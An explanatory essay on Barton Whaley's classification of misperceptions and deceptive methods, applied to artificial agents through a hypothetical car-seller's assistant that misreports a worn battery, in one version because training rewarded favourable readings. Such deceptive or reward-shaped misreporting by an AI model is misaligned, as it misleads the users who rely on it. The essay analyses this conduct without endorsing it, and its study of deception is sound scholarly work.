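# Deliberate deception, unintended misleading and self-deception: Whaley's taxonomy and its use for artificial agents

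## Beliefs, intentions and the ways of being misled

Deception is deliberately causing someone else to believe something false. People can also mislead each other by accident, misinterpret what they see, or convince themselves of things that aren't true. Barton Whaley (1928–2013), an American scholar of military deception, used the term "misperception" for any false belief or impression, whatever its cause. He classified misperceptions by who causes them and whether it is intentional.

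The seller of a used electric car has a software assistant that reads the car's sensors and answers questions. After using it, a buyer believes that the battery is sound, when it is worn out. This could happen in four ways. In the first, the assistant has a correct reading but tells her the battery is sound because that makes a sale more likely. In the second, the sensor is faulty and the assistant passes on its reading. In the third, the assistant receives both favourable and unfavourable readings but discounts the unfavourable ones because its training rewarded it for favourable ones. It then faithfully reports its inflated estimate. In the fourth, the assistant displays the correct figure, 61 per cent of original capacity, but the buyer mistakes this for the current charge, which she could restore by plugging the car in overnight.

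She ends up with the same false belief and the same loss in each case, but the cases differ in where the error came in and what anyone was trying to do.

A belief, as the term is used here, is a state that represents the world in a certain way and guides what its holder does. The buyer believes that the battery is sound, so she pays the full price. The assistant that misreports a correct reading and the one with the faulty sensor give the same answer, but they differ mainly in what they believed when they gave it. With software, it is hard to establish what the system believed, and even to state it.

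### Intention and foresight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three uses of "intention": intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The second matters most in cases of misleading. A seller can say "the battery is sound" intending either to inform the buyer or to fool her.

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The dishonest assistant plans to make a statement that gives the buyer a false belief, which will lead to the sale. Because an agent intends its means as well as its ends, the assistant intends her to hold that false belief, even if it does not care about her being wrong for its own sake.

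An agent expects a merely foreseen effect but does not act to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve, and so intends their deaths. The other bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die, but does not intend their deaths because the plan does not depend on them.

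Suppose the car seller shortens the assistant's report to fit a phone screen and cuts the line about the battery. He expects a few buyers to conclude that the battery is sound. If he would have made the same cut even if nobody drew that conclusion, their error is a side effect. Formal definitions for artificial agents rest on a related question, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states as follows: would the agent have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway? If the buyer had been certain to believe the battery was sound anyway, the dishonest assistant would have had no reason to tell her so.

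Ordinary speech blurs this line. A man paid to pump water into a house carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. So a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Joshua Knobe's experiments of the 2000s also indicate that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An angry buyer's conviction that the seller misled her deliberately is therefore rather weak evidence that he intended to.

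Some effects are also so closely tied to the chosen means that it is hard to intend one without the other. A seller who dims the display until nobody can read the battery figure can hardly claim that he intended only to dim it. Writers on double effect call this the problem of closeness, and they have not settled it.

### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under these definitions, a person can lie without deceiving anyone and can deceive without lying.

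"Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure". If the buyer distrusts the assistant and checks the battery with her own meter, the assistant has not deceived her. It has still lied, if software can lie at all, because whether a statement is a lie does not depend on whether anyone believes it. A lie need not be false either. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner who believes that a comrade is hiding with his cousins tells his captors that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the captors arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive his captors about where the comrade was, because what he told them was true.

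A speaker can also deceive by saying something true. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that they have not met, Mary has deceived him without saying anything untrue. Philosophers call this paltering. An assistant palters if it answers a question about the battery with "it passed its last inspection" when that inspection was four years ago. Deception doesn't require words either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which applies these distinctions to research on the internals of AI systems, gives the examples of feints and dummies in sport and of omitting information from a conversation. A monitor that only checked whether an assistant's statements were false would miss all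 of these.

Philosophers dispute whether every lie aims to deceive. In an example from Thomas Carson, a student tells the dean that he did not cheat, though he knows the dean knows he did. He does not expect or want to convince the dean; he denies it because the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson counts the denial as a lie. Others reply that in such a setting the student is not really vouching for the truth of his words. If Carson is right, some lies have no deceptive purpose. Fallis's *Lying and Deception* raises the possibility that the traditional definition, which requires an intent to deceive, would still capture the type of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

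Some definitions of deception include failed attempts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models (AI systems trained to continue text), starts from a definition in psychology on which deception is a deliberate attempt "whether successful or not". Deception rates measured that way count attempts, even if nobody believed them. Some philosophers also use "deceive" for causing a false belief by accident. Many others hold that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without the intention. Whaley likewise uses "deception" only for the deliberate case.

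### Agents and theory of mind

So far we have attributed beliefs and plans to the assistant, just as we have to the seller. Whether this is justified depends on what an agent is. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

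In their worked example, a mouse chooses between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change heads left, which is the evidence of agency. A program that selects its actions by their expected results passes the same test, whether or not it is conscious.

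Systems that have finished learning, however, often fail the test by themselves. A thermostat will not adapt if someone changes its heater so that it cools the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding successful actions, because the learned policy is frozen once training stops. If buyers were no longer swayed by the word "sound", an assistant with a frozen habit of saying it would keep saying it until it was retrained. Its aim of making sales therefore belongs to the training process as much as to the program. An assistant that works out afresh, for each buyer, which answer is most likely to sell the car would pass the test by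 itself.

Attributing beliefs to a program also requires choosing between two standards. The more liberal is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting a system's behaviour by modelling it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires that fit what it does. The stricter standard requires the system to contain an explicit representation of the thing believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the more liberal standard and holds that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead. It also cautions that the beliefs of language models are unstable and depend on context far more than those of people or animals. This seriously complicates the battery case, because an assistant might treat the battery as worn out when it schedules a repair and as sound when it talks to a buyer. There may then be no single answer to what it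 believed.

Unlike its faulty-sensor counterpart, the dishonest assistant also needs some grasp of what the buyer believes. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others "theory of mind", a term that David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in 1978 in a paper on chimpanzees. To plan a deception, an agent has to distinguish the battery's actual condition from what the buyer will believe about it, and predict her behaviour from that false belief. If the listener distrusts the speaker, a deceiver must also consider what the listener believes about the deceiver's own intentions. In an old joke, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully answers "to Pinsk", expecting Trofim to take this for a lie and conclude that he is going to Minsk.

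Some researchers use a less demanding definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that cognitive science links deception to theory of mind, but leaves intention out of its definition. The survey counts a signal from an AI system as deceptive if the signal leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. An assistant that says "sound" only because training reinforced the word would qualify, even if it had no model of the buyer. With this definition, investigators don't have to answer the difficult question of what the machine believes, but they group that assistant with the one that planned its answer.

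### Whaley, Bell and the summer in Dublin

Whaley reached these questions through the study of war. He earned a degree in Chinese studies at Berkeley and served in Tokyo with the intelligence section of US Army Psychological Warfare during the Korean War, according to his obituary at Dignity Memorial. He then studied in London and completed a doctorate at MIT in 1969. He was also a magician and wrote prize-winning books on conjuring and on gambling cheats.

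Whaley's thesis began as an attempt to apply Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation of the Japanese surprise attack on Pearl Harbor to Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter had argued that there were warnings of the Japanese attack (signals), but that only hindsight could separate them from the mass of irrelevant information (noise). Whaley concluded instead that the Germans had achieved surprise by deceiving the Soviets, and he later came to think that Japan had similarly deceived the Americans. Wohlstetter's analysts resemble the buyer in the battery example who misreads a display that nobody has tampered with, whereas Whaley thought somebody had arranged what the analysts saw.

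In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) assembled 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 to find out how often each explanation of surprise held. Sixty-eight were cases of strategic surprise or deception, which he believed were all or nearly all such cases in those wars. Another 47 were selected tactical examples, and the other 53 had no specific evidence of surprise or deception. Contrary to his expectations, he found that signals and noise explained few of the surprises, and those only weakly, while deception better explained most of them. By 1979 he had drafted a larger database, DECEPTR, with 232 battles from 20 wars.

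The collection is poor evidence of how common deception is in war, and Whaley warned that his selected examples were not random samples. Only six cases had come to him already labelled as deception. For the rest, his rule of thumb was to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise, and to follow up even faint hints in independent sources. This method will tend to find more deception among the surprises, partly because the search is most thorough there. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80 per cent. A classification of misperceptions does not depend on such figures, because it lists the kinds of misperception without estimating how common each is.

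Whaley's classification grew out of a consulting job in the late 1970s, when Mathtech, a research firm with a government contract to investigate deception, recruited him for a panel of specialists. Whaley brought in his friend J. Bowyer Bell, who studied terrorism and insurgency. Bell tells the story in his 1991 introduction to their book *Cheating and Deception* (1982). By his account, nobody on the panel except Whaley knew much about deception, and the two men decided that a typology might be essential for discussing the subject at all. They wrote it in the summer of 1979 in Dublin, where Bell was following the Irish Troubles. It became "The Dublin Papers", one on the structure of deception and one on its process.

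Bell and Whaley found that only magicians had examined what deception is. Military planners had at least recognised that it consists largely of hiding the truth or showing the false, with both always present to some degree, and Bell and Whaley built on that idea. No sponsor wanted the work, and they turned it into a popular book under the joint pseudonym J. Barton Bowyer. Whaley developed the theory in a short article of March 1982, "Toward a General Theory of Deception". Bell regarded self-deception as outside their inquiry because nobody consciously designs it for a purpose and an advantage, but Whaley's classification includes it alongside deception proper.

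## Whaley's classification of misperceptions and of deceptive methods

Whaley's classification has two levels. The upper level, which he set out in "Toward a General Theory of Deception", sorts misperceptions by origin. The lower level sorts only the deliberate deceptions, by method. Whaley worked out the lower level with Bell, and writers on computer security later borrowed it.

### Where a misperception comes from

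The National Research Council's *A Broader Concept of Deception* (1991), an American review of research on deception, summarises the upper level of Whaley's classification. Some misperceptions are "other-induced", meaning that another agent caused them. Whaley calls these deception if that agent meant to mislead, and misrepresentation if not. "Unintended misleading" is a safer name for the second category, because "misrepresentation" in contract law covers both fraudulent and innocent statements. Other misperceptions are "self-induced", and the Council equates these with what people ordinarily call self-deception.

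The place of illusion is uncertain. An illusion arises from the limits of the perceiver's senses or mind, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, and nobody's motives explain it. The Council lists illusions as a third branch, next to the other-induced and self-induced errors. But if the first division is between errors that other agents cause and errors that arise in the perceiver, it leaves no room for a third branch, and illusion belongs beside self-deception. The Council's summary is too brief to settle which arrangement Whaley intended. The two-branch reading produces this grid:

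| | On purpose, or from a motive | Without purpose or motive |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent causes the error | Deliberate deception | Unintended misleading |
| The error arises in the perceiver | Self-deception | Illusion |

"On purpose" has a fairly clear meaning in the top row of the grid, where a seller either did or did not set out to fool a buyer. Its meaning is doubtful in the bottom row, because philosophers disagree about whether self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. Motive is a safer way to separate self-deception from illusion. Someone who thinks a stick in water is bent has no reason to want it bent, whereas someone who keeps finding reasons to trust a dishonest friend probably wants to keep the friendship.

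Some philosophers count accidental misleading as deception, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who divided deception into eight kinds in 1977. Figures for how often people or machines "deceive" are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

Whaley had also tried to classify misperception in an unpublished 1980 manuscript, *A Typology of Misperception or The Ways We Can Be Wrong*. Pappa and Dirie, in *Unlikely Bedfellows?*, a 2025 paper on deceiving computer intruders, report that he complained of a "poverty of theory" about misperception and gave it two dimensions. One is variety, since people can be wrong about the same thing in several ways. The other is intensity, the degree to which they are wrong, in one respect or across several. The buyer of the used car might be slightly wrong about the battery, thinking it has 75 per cent of its capacity when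 it has 61, and badly wrong about the seller's honesty. The four categories in the grid leave out intensity, so they do not distinguish a trivial deception from a ruinous one.

The buyer could come to believe that her worn battery was sound in four ways, and only the first is easy to classify. In that case, the assistant misreports a correct reading, which is deception if software can have intentions. If the sensor is faulty, the assistant misleads her unintentionally. The assistant is then wrong too, but its error comes from the failure of its only sense, the sensor, so the nearest category for that error is illusion.

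The assistant that discounts unfavourable readings forms a mistaken belief of its own, which resembles self-deception. It also causes the buyer to form a mistaken belief, which is unintended misleading. The classification therefore applies to each belief of a particular person or system, and one episode may need several labels.

The division between other-induced and self-induced errors gives no rule for how much another agent must contribute before an error counts as other-induced. The buyer who takes "61 per cent" for the current charge had no motive for the mistake. If the screen said "61 per cent of original capacity", nobody misinformed her, and she seems to have suffered an illusion. If it showed only a number next to a battery symbol, the designer contributed to her error, which then looks more like the result of unintended misleading. Most displays fall between these two.

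### Hiding and showing

Like the military planners before him, Whaley held that every deception both hides something real and shows something false. He called the hiding "dissimulation" and the showing "simulation", and divided each into three forms. Bell and Whaley define these forms by what happens to a thing's characteristics, meaning any features by which someone could recognise it.

The three methods of hiding are masking, repackaging and dazzling. Masking conceals a thing's characteristics or matches them to the background. To move a noisy submarine from Murmansk to Cuba, the Soviet navy sailed it directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise hid it from American listening devices for some time. Repackaging replaces some of a thing's characteristics with those of something else. In the Korean War, the Chinese army made its force look weaker than it was by giving its units the names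 of smaller ones, calling a corps a division and a division a regiment. Dazzling is used when the target already knows the thing is there. For example, a false bow wave painted on a warship makes the ship's speed hard to judge.

The methods of showing are mimicking, inventing and decoying. Mimicking copies the characteristics of something real. According to Bell and Whaley, the Germans approached the Belgian fortress of Liège in August 1914 with six brigades, about 20,000 men, who wore the badges of five different corps to look like a force of about 150,000. The Belgians withdrew their own 20,000 infantry. Inventing creates something new. During the Second World War, the British gave a dead body the identity of a fictional officer and let it wash up on the Spanish coast with misleading papers, which they expected to reach the Germans. Decoying offers the target an alternative, as when a quarterback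 in American football looks left and runs right.

Deceivers often need to alter very few characteristics. A hat on a stick has only one characteristic of a soldier, but it may be enough to draw fire. At the other extreme, an identical twin who sits his brother's exam has all his brother's characteristics except his identity. How many the deceiver needs depends on what the target checks. Bell and Whaley describe a case in which a thumbprint was enough. An illiterate pensioner in Toronto endorsed his cheques with his thumbprint, and when he died, his family cut off the thumb, preserved it in formaldehyde and went on endorsing the cheques with it for some years, until a door-to-door survey of pensioners in 1979.

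The altered characteristics reach the target through a channel, such as eyesight or intercepted radio. If the target accepts them as real, Bell and Whaley call the result an "illusion". This is confusing, because in the upper level of the classification the same word means an error that nobody arranged. Bell and Whaley point out that a planner can anticipate the target's acceptance but cannot control it. Suppose a general has his men stir up dust on the left to make the enemy expect an attack there, and then attacks on the right. The enemy commander may recognize the trick, or he may believe there is an army on the left but react in an unexpected way that ruins the plan.

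### Patton's five armies

In 1944 General George Patton had to move the US Third Army north to relieve Bastogne, which the Germans were besieging. His deception planners knew that the Germans would notice the move, if only from the volume of radio traffic, so masking was ruled out. Repackaging was little better, because an army on the march is hard to pass off as anything else. The planners therefore sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

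German listeners could tell, correctly, that the Third Army was moving, but they couldn't pick out the genuine orders. An analyst with no reason to prefer one set over another would have had a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly. A sixth set would have reduced this to one in six and required only a little more radio traffic. Five armies with the same name would also have alerted the analyst to a trick, but the trick could still have worked because he could know that four of the five were false without knowing which four.

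Bell and Whaley classify this as dazzling, although the planners also used inventing, to create four armies, and mimicking, to make false orders resemble real ones. Dazzling is harder to distinguish from decoying here, since each phantom army offered the Germans an alternative. According to Bell and Whaley's chart of the methods, dazzling makes the target less certain of the true pattern, while decoying adds a false pattern and makes the target more certain of it.

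Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, whose work the National Research Council also reviews, similarly distinguish between deceptions that increase ambiguity and those that reduce it by making one wrong alternative attractive. The British reduced ambiguity before the third battle of Gaza, in the First World War, when they let the Turks capture a haversack of false documents. The documents pointed to an attack on Gaza, but the real attack came at Beersheba. Patton's planners, by contrast, did not need the Germans to settle on any particular wrong answer.

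This makes dazzling hard to fit under the definition of deception as causing a false belief. An analyst who gives each of the five armies a probability of one in five does not know which is real, but he has not made a mistake. He would be mistaken if he settled on a phantom or believed that all five existed. Bell and Whaley say only that the orders confounded the Germans, not whether anyone came to believe something false, so under this definition the planners may have confused the Germans without deceiving them.

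### Does hiding always involve showing?

Pairing each of the three ways of hiding with each of the three ways of showing gives nine types of deception, which Whaley claimed cover every case. The Trojan horse, for example, combines masking (the soldiers were out of sight) with inventing (the Greeks made a gift that had not existed before).

The number nine depends on the assumption that hiding and showing always occur together, which neither Whaley nor Bell held consistently. In an unpublished 1974 work described by Pappa and Dirie, Whaley imagines burying a bag of gold coins in his backyard. He hides the coins while suggesting that they are somewhere else and that he is poor. In their book, though, Bell and Whaley write that all showing involves hiding but that hiding "almost never involves showing". Two decades later, Bell co-wrote the report *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (Yuill,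 Feer and colleagues, 2004), which states that most hiding does involve showing something else instead, and that showing the false usually involves hiding the real.

Nine is the right number of types only if every deception has one main method of hiding and one of showing. If hiding can occur alone, masking, repackaging and dazzling are each complete deceptions, and there are twelve types. If a deceiver can use several methods at once, which Bell and Whaley allow, there are seven possible selections of hiding methods (any one, any two or all three) and seven of showing methods, or 49 combinations.

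Part of the disagreement is over what counts as showing. A neighbour who looks over Whaley's fence sees an ordinary lawn. If an ordinary lawn counts as a display, hiding always shows something. But if the neighbour has never wondered whether Whaley owns gold, he has no opinion about it and doesn't come to believe that Whaley is poor.

Yuill and colleagues distinguish hiding that misrepresents something from denial, which only conceals it. People who draw their curtains while out of town usually conceal the inside of the house without misrepresenting anything. The hiding is deceptive if someone draws the curtains to make a house with a fugitive inside look unremarkable to the police. The seller's assistant would be using denial if it refused to discuss the battery, which would leave the buyer ignorant but free to hire a mechanic. If it instead gave her a list headed "Faults found" that omitted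 the battery, the list would imply that the battery had no fault.

However, the curtains look the same from the street in both cases, and only the purpose differs. The six methods also look the same whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Bell and Whaley apply them to camouflaged insects, which have no plans, and a careless designer who puts the battery figure on page nine of a report masks it as effectively as a cheat would. Recognising one of the methods is therefore not evidence of intent. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as what the designer knew, or whether the figure moved to page nine only after the battery wore out.

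### Testing the classification

The National Research Council described Whaley's taxonomy as the only one anyone had tested. Whaley took an exhaustive list of magic tricks and placed every trick in one of his nine types. This is some evidence that the types are broad enough, but the test was easy because he had built the scheme largely from examples of war and conjuring. He had also consulted con artists, poker players, fencers and mystery writers, among others. A list of frauds or forgeries might have been a harder test.

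Magic is also unusual because the audience knows that the magician intends to fool them and would be disappointed if he didn't. Most deceivers need their targets to suspect nothing. The Council concluded that magic is probably not the best model for deception in general, although several late nineteenth-century psychologists had used it as one.

Whaley was also the only judge. When the Council wrote, nobody had checked whether other people would put the same tricks in the same types. A simple check would be to have two judges sort the tricks separately, then correct their rate of agreement for chance. If all nine types were equally common, judges who guessed at random would agree about 11 per cent of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. If the judges agreed on 60 per cent of tricks, kappa would be (0.60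 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.55, which most researchers would call moderate. Without such a figure, Whaley's result shows only that he could always find a type for a trick, not that the trick determined which type he chose.

Bell and Whaley also write that any deception outside the six categories is "not a true deception" but a "conceit". Taken literally, this rules out counterexamples, because any seventh method would count as a conceit. Their examples of conceits include purple bouffant hairdos, obviously false beauty spots, and the beards on statues of female pharaohs, which lent the rulers legitimacy without misleading anyone about their sex. These examples are more reasonable than the rule, because none of them causes a false belief, and that is a good reason to exclude them whether or not they fit a category. A fair test of the scheme would first use that criterion to collect deceptions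 and then try to sort them into the six categories.

Some deceptions that meet the criterion are hard to place in the scheme. One is Pavel's truthful answer to Trofim in the joke about Pinsk. His trick is to tell an unexpected truth that the target will disbelieve, which Bell and Whaley discuss under decoying. But decoying is a way of showing the false, and Pavel said nothing false. His answer fits only if "showing the false" means giving the target a false impression by any means, and on that reading it is hard to think of a deception that wouldn't fit somewhere.

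### Whether the methods exclude one another

Bell and Whaley's own examples suggest that the methods overlap. In the First World War, the British fitted old tramp steamers with hidden guns to lure German submarines. After a torpedo hit the *Farnsborough*, part of its crew pretended to panic and took to the lifeboats while the gun crews stayed hidden on board. The submarine surfaced to finish the ship off, and the *Farnsborough* sank it. Bell and Whaley give these ships as an example of repackaging in one chapter and describe them as mimicking weak vessels in the next. Both descriptions are correct, because a warship repackaged as a tramp steamer has to copy the features of a tramp steamer. Whenever a deceiver repackages one thing as another real thing, he also mimics the second thing. The two terms then describe the same act, so the methods do not vary independently, although the nine combinations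 imply that they do.

Mimicking and inventing are also hard to distinguish. The British navy rebuilt merchant ships as dummy battleships, with wooden or canvas superstructures and 9,000 tons of stone in each hull to make them sit low in the water. Nine of the first ten copied existing ships. The tenth copied the *Audacious*, which had already sunk, to hide the loss from German intelligence. It mimicked a real ship, but it could also count as inventing because that ship no longer existed. Bell and Whaley classify the whole fleet as mimicking with elements of decoying and dazzling.

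In other cases the methods do distinguish ruses that look alike. The Mongols raised dust to hide their movements, which is masking. A general who raises dust to suggest an army on the left is mimicking one, because he wants the enemy to believe in something false rather than miss something real. A ruse can also change category partway through. In *Macbeth*, an army advances behind branches cut from Birnam Wood. According to Bell and Whaley, the soldiers are masked as long as nobody notices them, but once the wood begins to move they are dazzling Macbeth. The methods are best understood as describing what a ruse does to a particular target at a particular time, and one ruse can fit several.

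Computer security researchers, who use deception to defend networks, have found both uses and limits in the scheme. Yuill and colleagues start from its distinction between hiding and showing. They tested what they call a honeyfile, a bait file, perhaps named "passwords.txt", that triggers an alarm when an intruder opens it. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the defender has invented something desirable. But Yuill and colleagues care less about the method than the result. They insist that fooling the intruder has little value in itself, and that a planner should first decide what the intruder should do. They also advise planners to use as little falsehood as possible and to build the story around the real network, because the real parts don't have to be imitated and make the false ones more believable.

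Rowe (2006) argues in *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* that the six methods are too coarse for planning such defences. Mimicking, for example, covers an attacker who pretends to be a system administrator, a single decoy computer that poses as thousands of sites, and a false error message. Rowe proposes 32 categories, based mainly on the roles that linguists distinguish in describing an action, such as who does it, to what, where, when and why. In an email scam that steals passwords, the victim is wrong about the agent (a criminal, not the payment company), the purpose of entering the password, and where the link leads. Rowe's categories describe what the target is wrong about, while Bell and Whaley's describe how the deceiver produced the error. An investigator could use both, describing the email as mimicking with respect to the agent.

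Rowe's finer division has its own drawback, because one scam can need half a dozen labels. He judged the usefulness of each category partly by his own estimates, though he also counted examples of attacks in 314 articles from a newsletter on computer risks.

Later users do not always apply the six terms as Bell and Whaley defined them. Pappa and Dirie imagine a small charity whose defenders generate false traffic from many devices towards a decoy computer, so that an intruder in the network thinks it valuable and attacks it. Pappa and Dirie describe "dazzling" the intruder with a familiar network layout, which lowers his suspicion and directs him to the decoy. By Bell and Whaley's definitions this is closer to mimicking and decoying, because the defenders want him to be confident about one wrong target, whereas dazzling would leave him unsure which of several targets was real. One example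 cannot show how often people disagree, but it is some reason to doubt that independent judges would classify cases as Whaley did.

### Which methods work best

The National Research Council ranks the methods, from most to least effective, as masking, repackaging, dazzling, mimicking, inventing and decoying. This ranking puts dazzling ahead of mimicking, which conflicts with the views that Pappa and Dirie found in Whaley's manuscript. Whaley reports that Bell thought masking and mimicking the most effective methods. Whaley agrees, and adds that dazzling and decoying are the least effective and mostly produce "a mere razzle dazzle effect".

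The two accounts agree if Whaley meant to rank the ways of hiding and the ways of showing separately. Masking would then come first and dazzling last among the ways of hiding, with mimicking first and decoying last among the ways of showing. This would match everything in the manuscript, and the Council may have combined the two lists.

In either version the ranking is expert opinion, and historical success rates would not easily confirm it. Deceivers such as Patton's planners turn to dazzling when the target already knows that the thing exists. Decoying suits a quarterback because he cannot hide that a play is coming. These methods would fail more often even if they were the best available in their circumstances, because they are used against targets who already know more. A useful comparison would have to match cases by how much the target already knew.

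### Quebec, 1759

The capture of Quebec is harder to classify at the upper level, because the French were partly mistaken and partly deceived. In Bell and Whaley's account, the French commander, the Marquis de Montcalm, placed his army on the open plain in front of the city and trusted the high bluff above the St Lawrence to protect the rear. Scouts told the British commander, James Wolfe, that a narrow and very difficult goat trail led up the bluff, and he took his army up it. His advance party spoke French to the few guards there and quietly overcame them. Wolfe then fought and won on ground he had chosen.

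The guards mistook the advance party for French soldiers, as Wolfe's men intended, so this is a clear case of deliberate deception. The method was mimicking, and the men copied only one characteristic of French soldiers, their language. Wolfe also masked the rest of his army by keeping it out of sight.

Wolfe, however, did nothing to produce Montcalm's belief that no army could climb the bluff. Bell and Whaley write that Montcalm was "deceived by his own perceptions", but this use of "deceived" is looser than Whaley's strict sense. They also warn that surprise does not prove deception: David surprised Goliath with a sling, but he only meant to kill him.

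Montcalm's assumption that the bluff was safe is better classed as an ordinary mistake than as self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description of self-deception, in which a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, because of some motivation or emotion, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Montcalm may have wanted the bluff to be safe, because he could then concentrate his army in front. But Bell and Whaley mention no contrary evidence that he ignored, and the few guards are weak evidence of hidden doubt, because a confident commander might post them as a routine precaution. In Whaley's scheme, an ordinary mistake of this kind is an illusion, although that word better suits perceptual errors, such as seeing a straight stick as bent in water, than errors of military judgement.

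Montcalm's third false belief, that no British army was coming up behind him that night, was the one that lost him the battle. It had two causes, his own assumption that the trail was impassable and Wolfe's ruses. If he had thought the trail passable, he would probably have guarded it with more than a handful of men, and a few words of French would not have got an army past them. If the guards had raised the alarm, he would have learned within minutes that he was wrong. Both causes were necessary, at least as Bell and Whaley tell the story, so the question of whether another agent or Montcalm himself induced the error has no single answer.

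It seems better to apply Whaley's categories to each cause of a belief than to label the belief by its larger cause, because nobody can measure whether the assumption or the ruses contributed more. Montcalm's third belief then came partly from an illusion and partly from deception. This keeps Whaley's distinctions but allows a misperception to belong to more than one category.

Such mixtures are probably common among successful deceptions. Yuill and colleagues advise that inducing an action is much easier if the target already plans or wants to take it, and they quote a theorist of military deception who recommends reinforcing what the target already perceives and desires. A planner who follows this advice will look for people who are already partly wrong. Wolfe's plan depended on Montcalm's existing confidence in the bluff. A car seller also uses an error he did not cause if he notices that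 the buyer has mistaken the battery's capacity for its charge and hurries her through the paperwork before she can ask.

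## Deliberate deception: what the deceiver must intend

A car seller who hurries a mistaken buyer through the paperwork says nothing false to her, and he did not cause her mistake. Whaley defined deception proper as deliberate misrepresentation, which is too brief to settle whether he deceives her. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions, and he deceives her under some of them but not others.

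### The four conditions

On the standard definition, a deceiver must cause the target to come to hold a false belief, believe that it is false, and intend the target to hold it. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* roughly defines deception as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs".

Without the first, a seller who merely hoped that the buyer would overlook the battery would deceive her whenever she did.

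The second requires the act to cause the belief. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, imagines an estate agent who dresses like an expert so that customers will think he is one. If a customer thinks so only because a friend told her, the agent has not deceived her.

Some ways of causing a false belief also don't seem to count as deception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew operates on Ben's brain and leaves him believing that there are vampires in England. Few people would call this deception. If Andrew instead convinces Ben by writing a book that claims to prove it, Andrew has deceived him. Mahon (2007), in *A Definition of Deceiving*, therefore requires that the deceived person's own agency be involved in forming the belief, and that the deceiver bring about the evidence that persuades them.

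Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, also holds that some intentionally caused false beliefs result from manipulation rather than deception, and defines deception in terms of communication. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, replies with a definition based on evidence. Fallis's definition fits Whaley's military examples better. A general who stirs up dust gives the enemy evidence of an army, but it is doubtful that he communicates anything. Heidenreich's requirement that the deceiver address the target is a mistake for a similar reason. Patton's planners wrote their false orders as if to their own side and meant the Germans to overhear them.

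If we drop the third condition, an honest seller who wrongly thinks the battery is sound counts as a deceiver when he tells the buyer so. He intends her to hold a belief that is in fact false, but he does not intend her to be wrong.

A speaker may neither believe nor disbelieve what he says. For example, Michael knows nothing about the state of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is actually dangerous. In one version of Carson's definition, the deceiver need only not believe the statement, so Michael deceives her. Mahon requires the deceiver to know or truly believe that the statement is false, so under his definition Michael does not deceive her about the bridge. An advantage of Carson's version is that a seller cannot escape the charge of deception by deliberately not looking at the battery reading. Mahon could answer that such a seller still deceives the buyer about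 something else, because he implies that he has grounds for what he says.

The fourth condition excludes a seller who cuts a line from a report to fit a phone screen, foreseeing but not intending that some buyers will misunderstand it. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should include this condition.

### Chisholm and Feehan's eight types

Chisholm and Feehan's 1977 article, "The Intent to Deceive", counts many more cases as deception. They distinguish causing an effect, which they call commission, from allowing it, which they call omission. A deception is positive if the target gains or keeps a false belief, and negative if the target loses a true belief or fails to gain one. These four effects, each either caused or allowed, make eight types. The car seller could be responsible for any of them:

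| Effect on the buyer | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief (positive) | He tells her that the worn battery is sound | He watches her misread the display and says nothing |
| Keeps a false belief (positive) | He hurries her so that she won't ask about it | He doesn't correct her when she mentions it |
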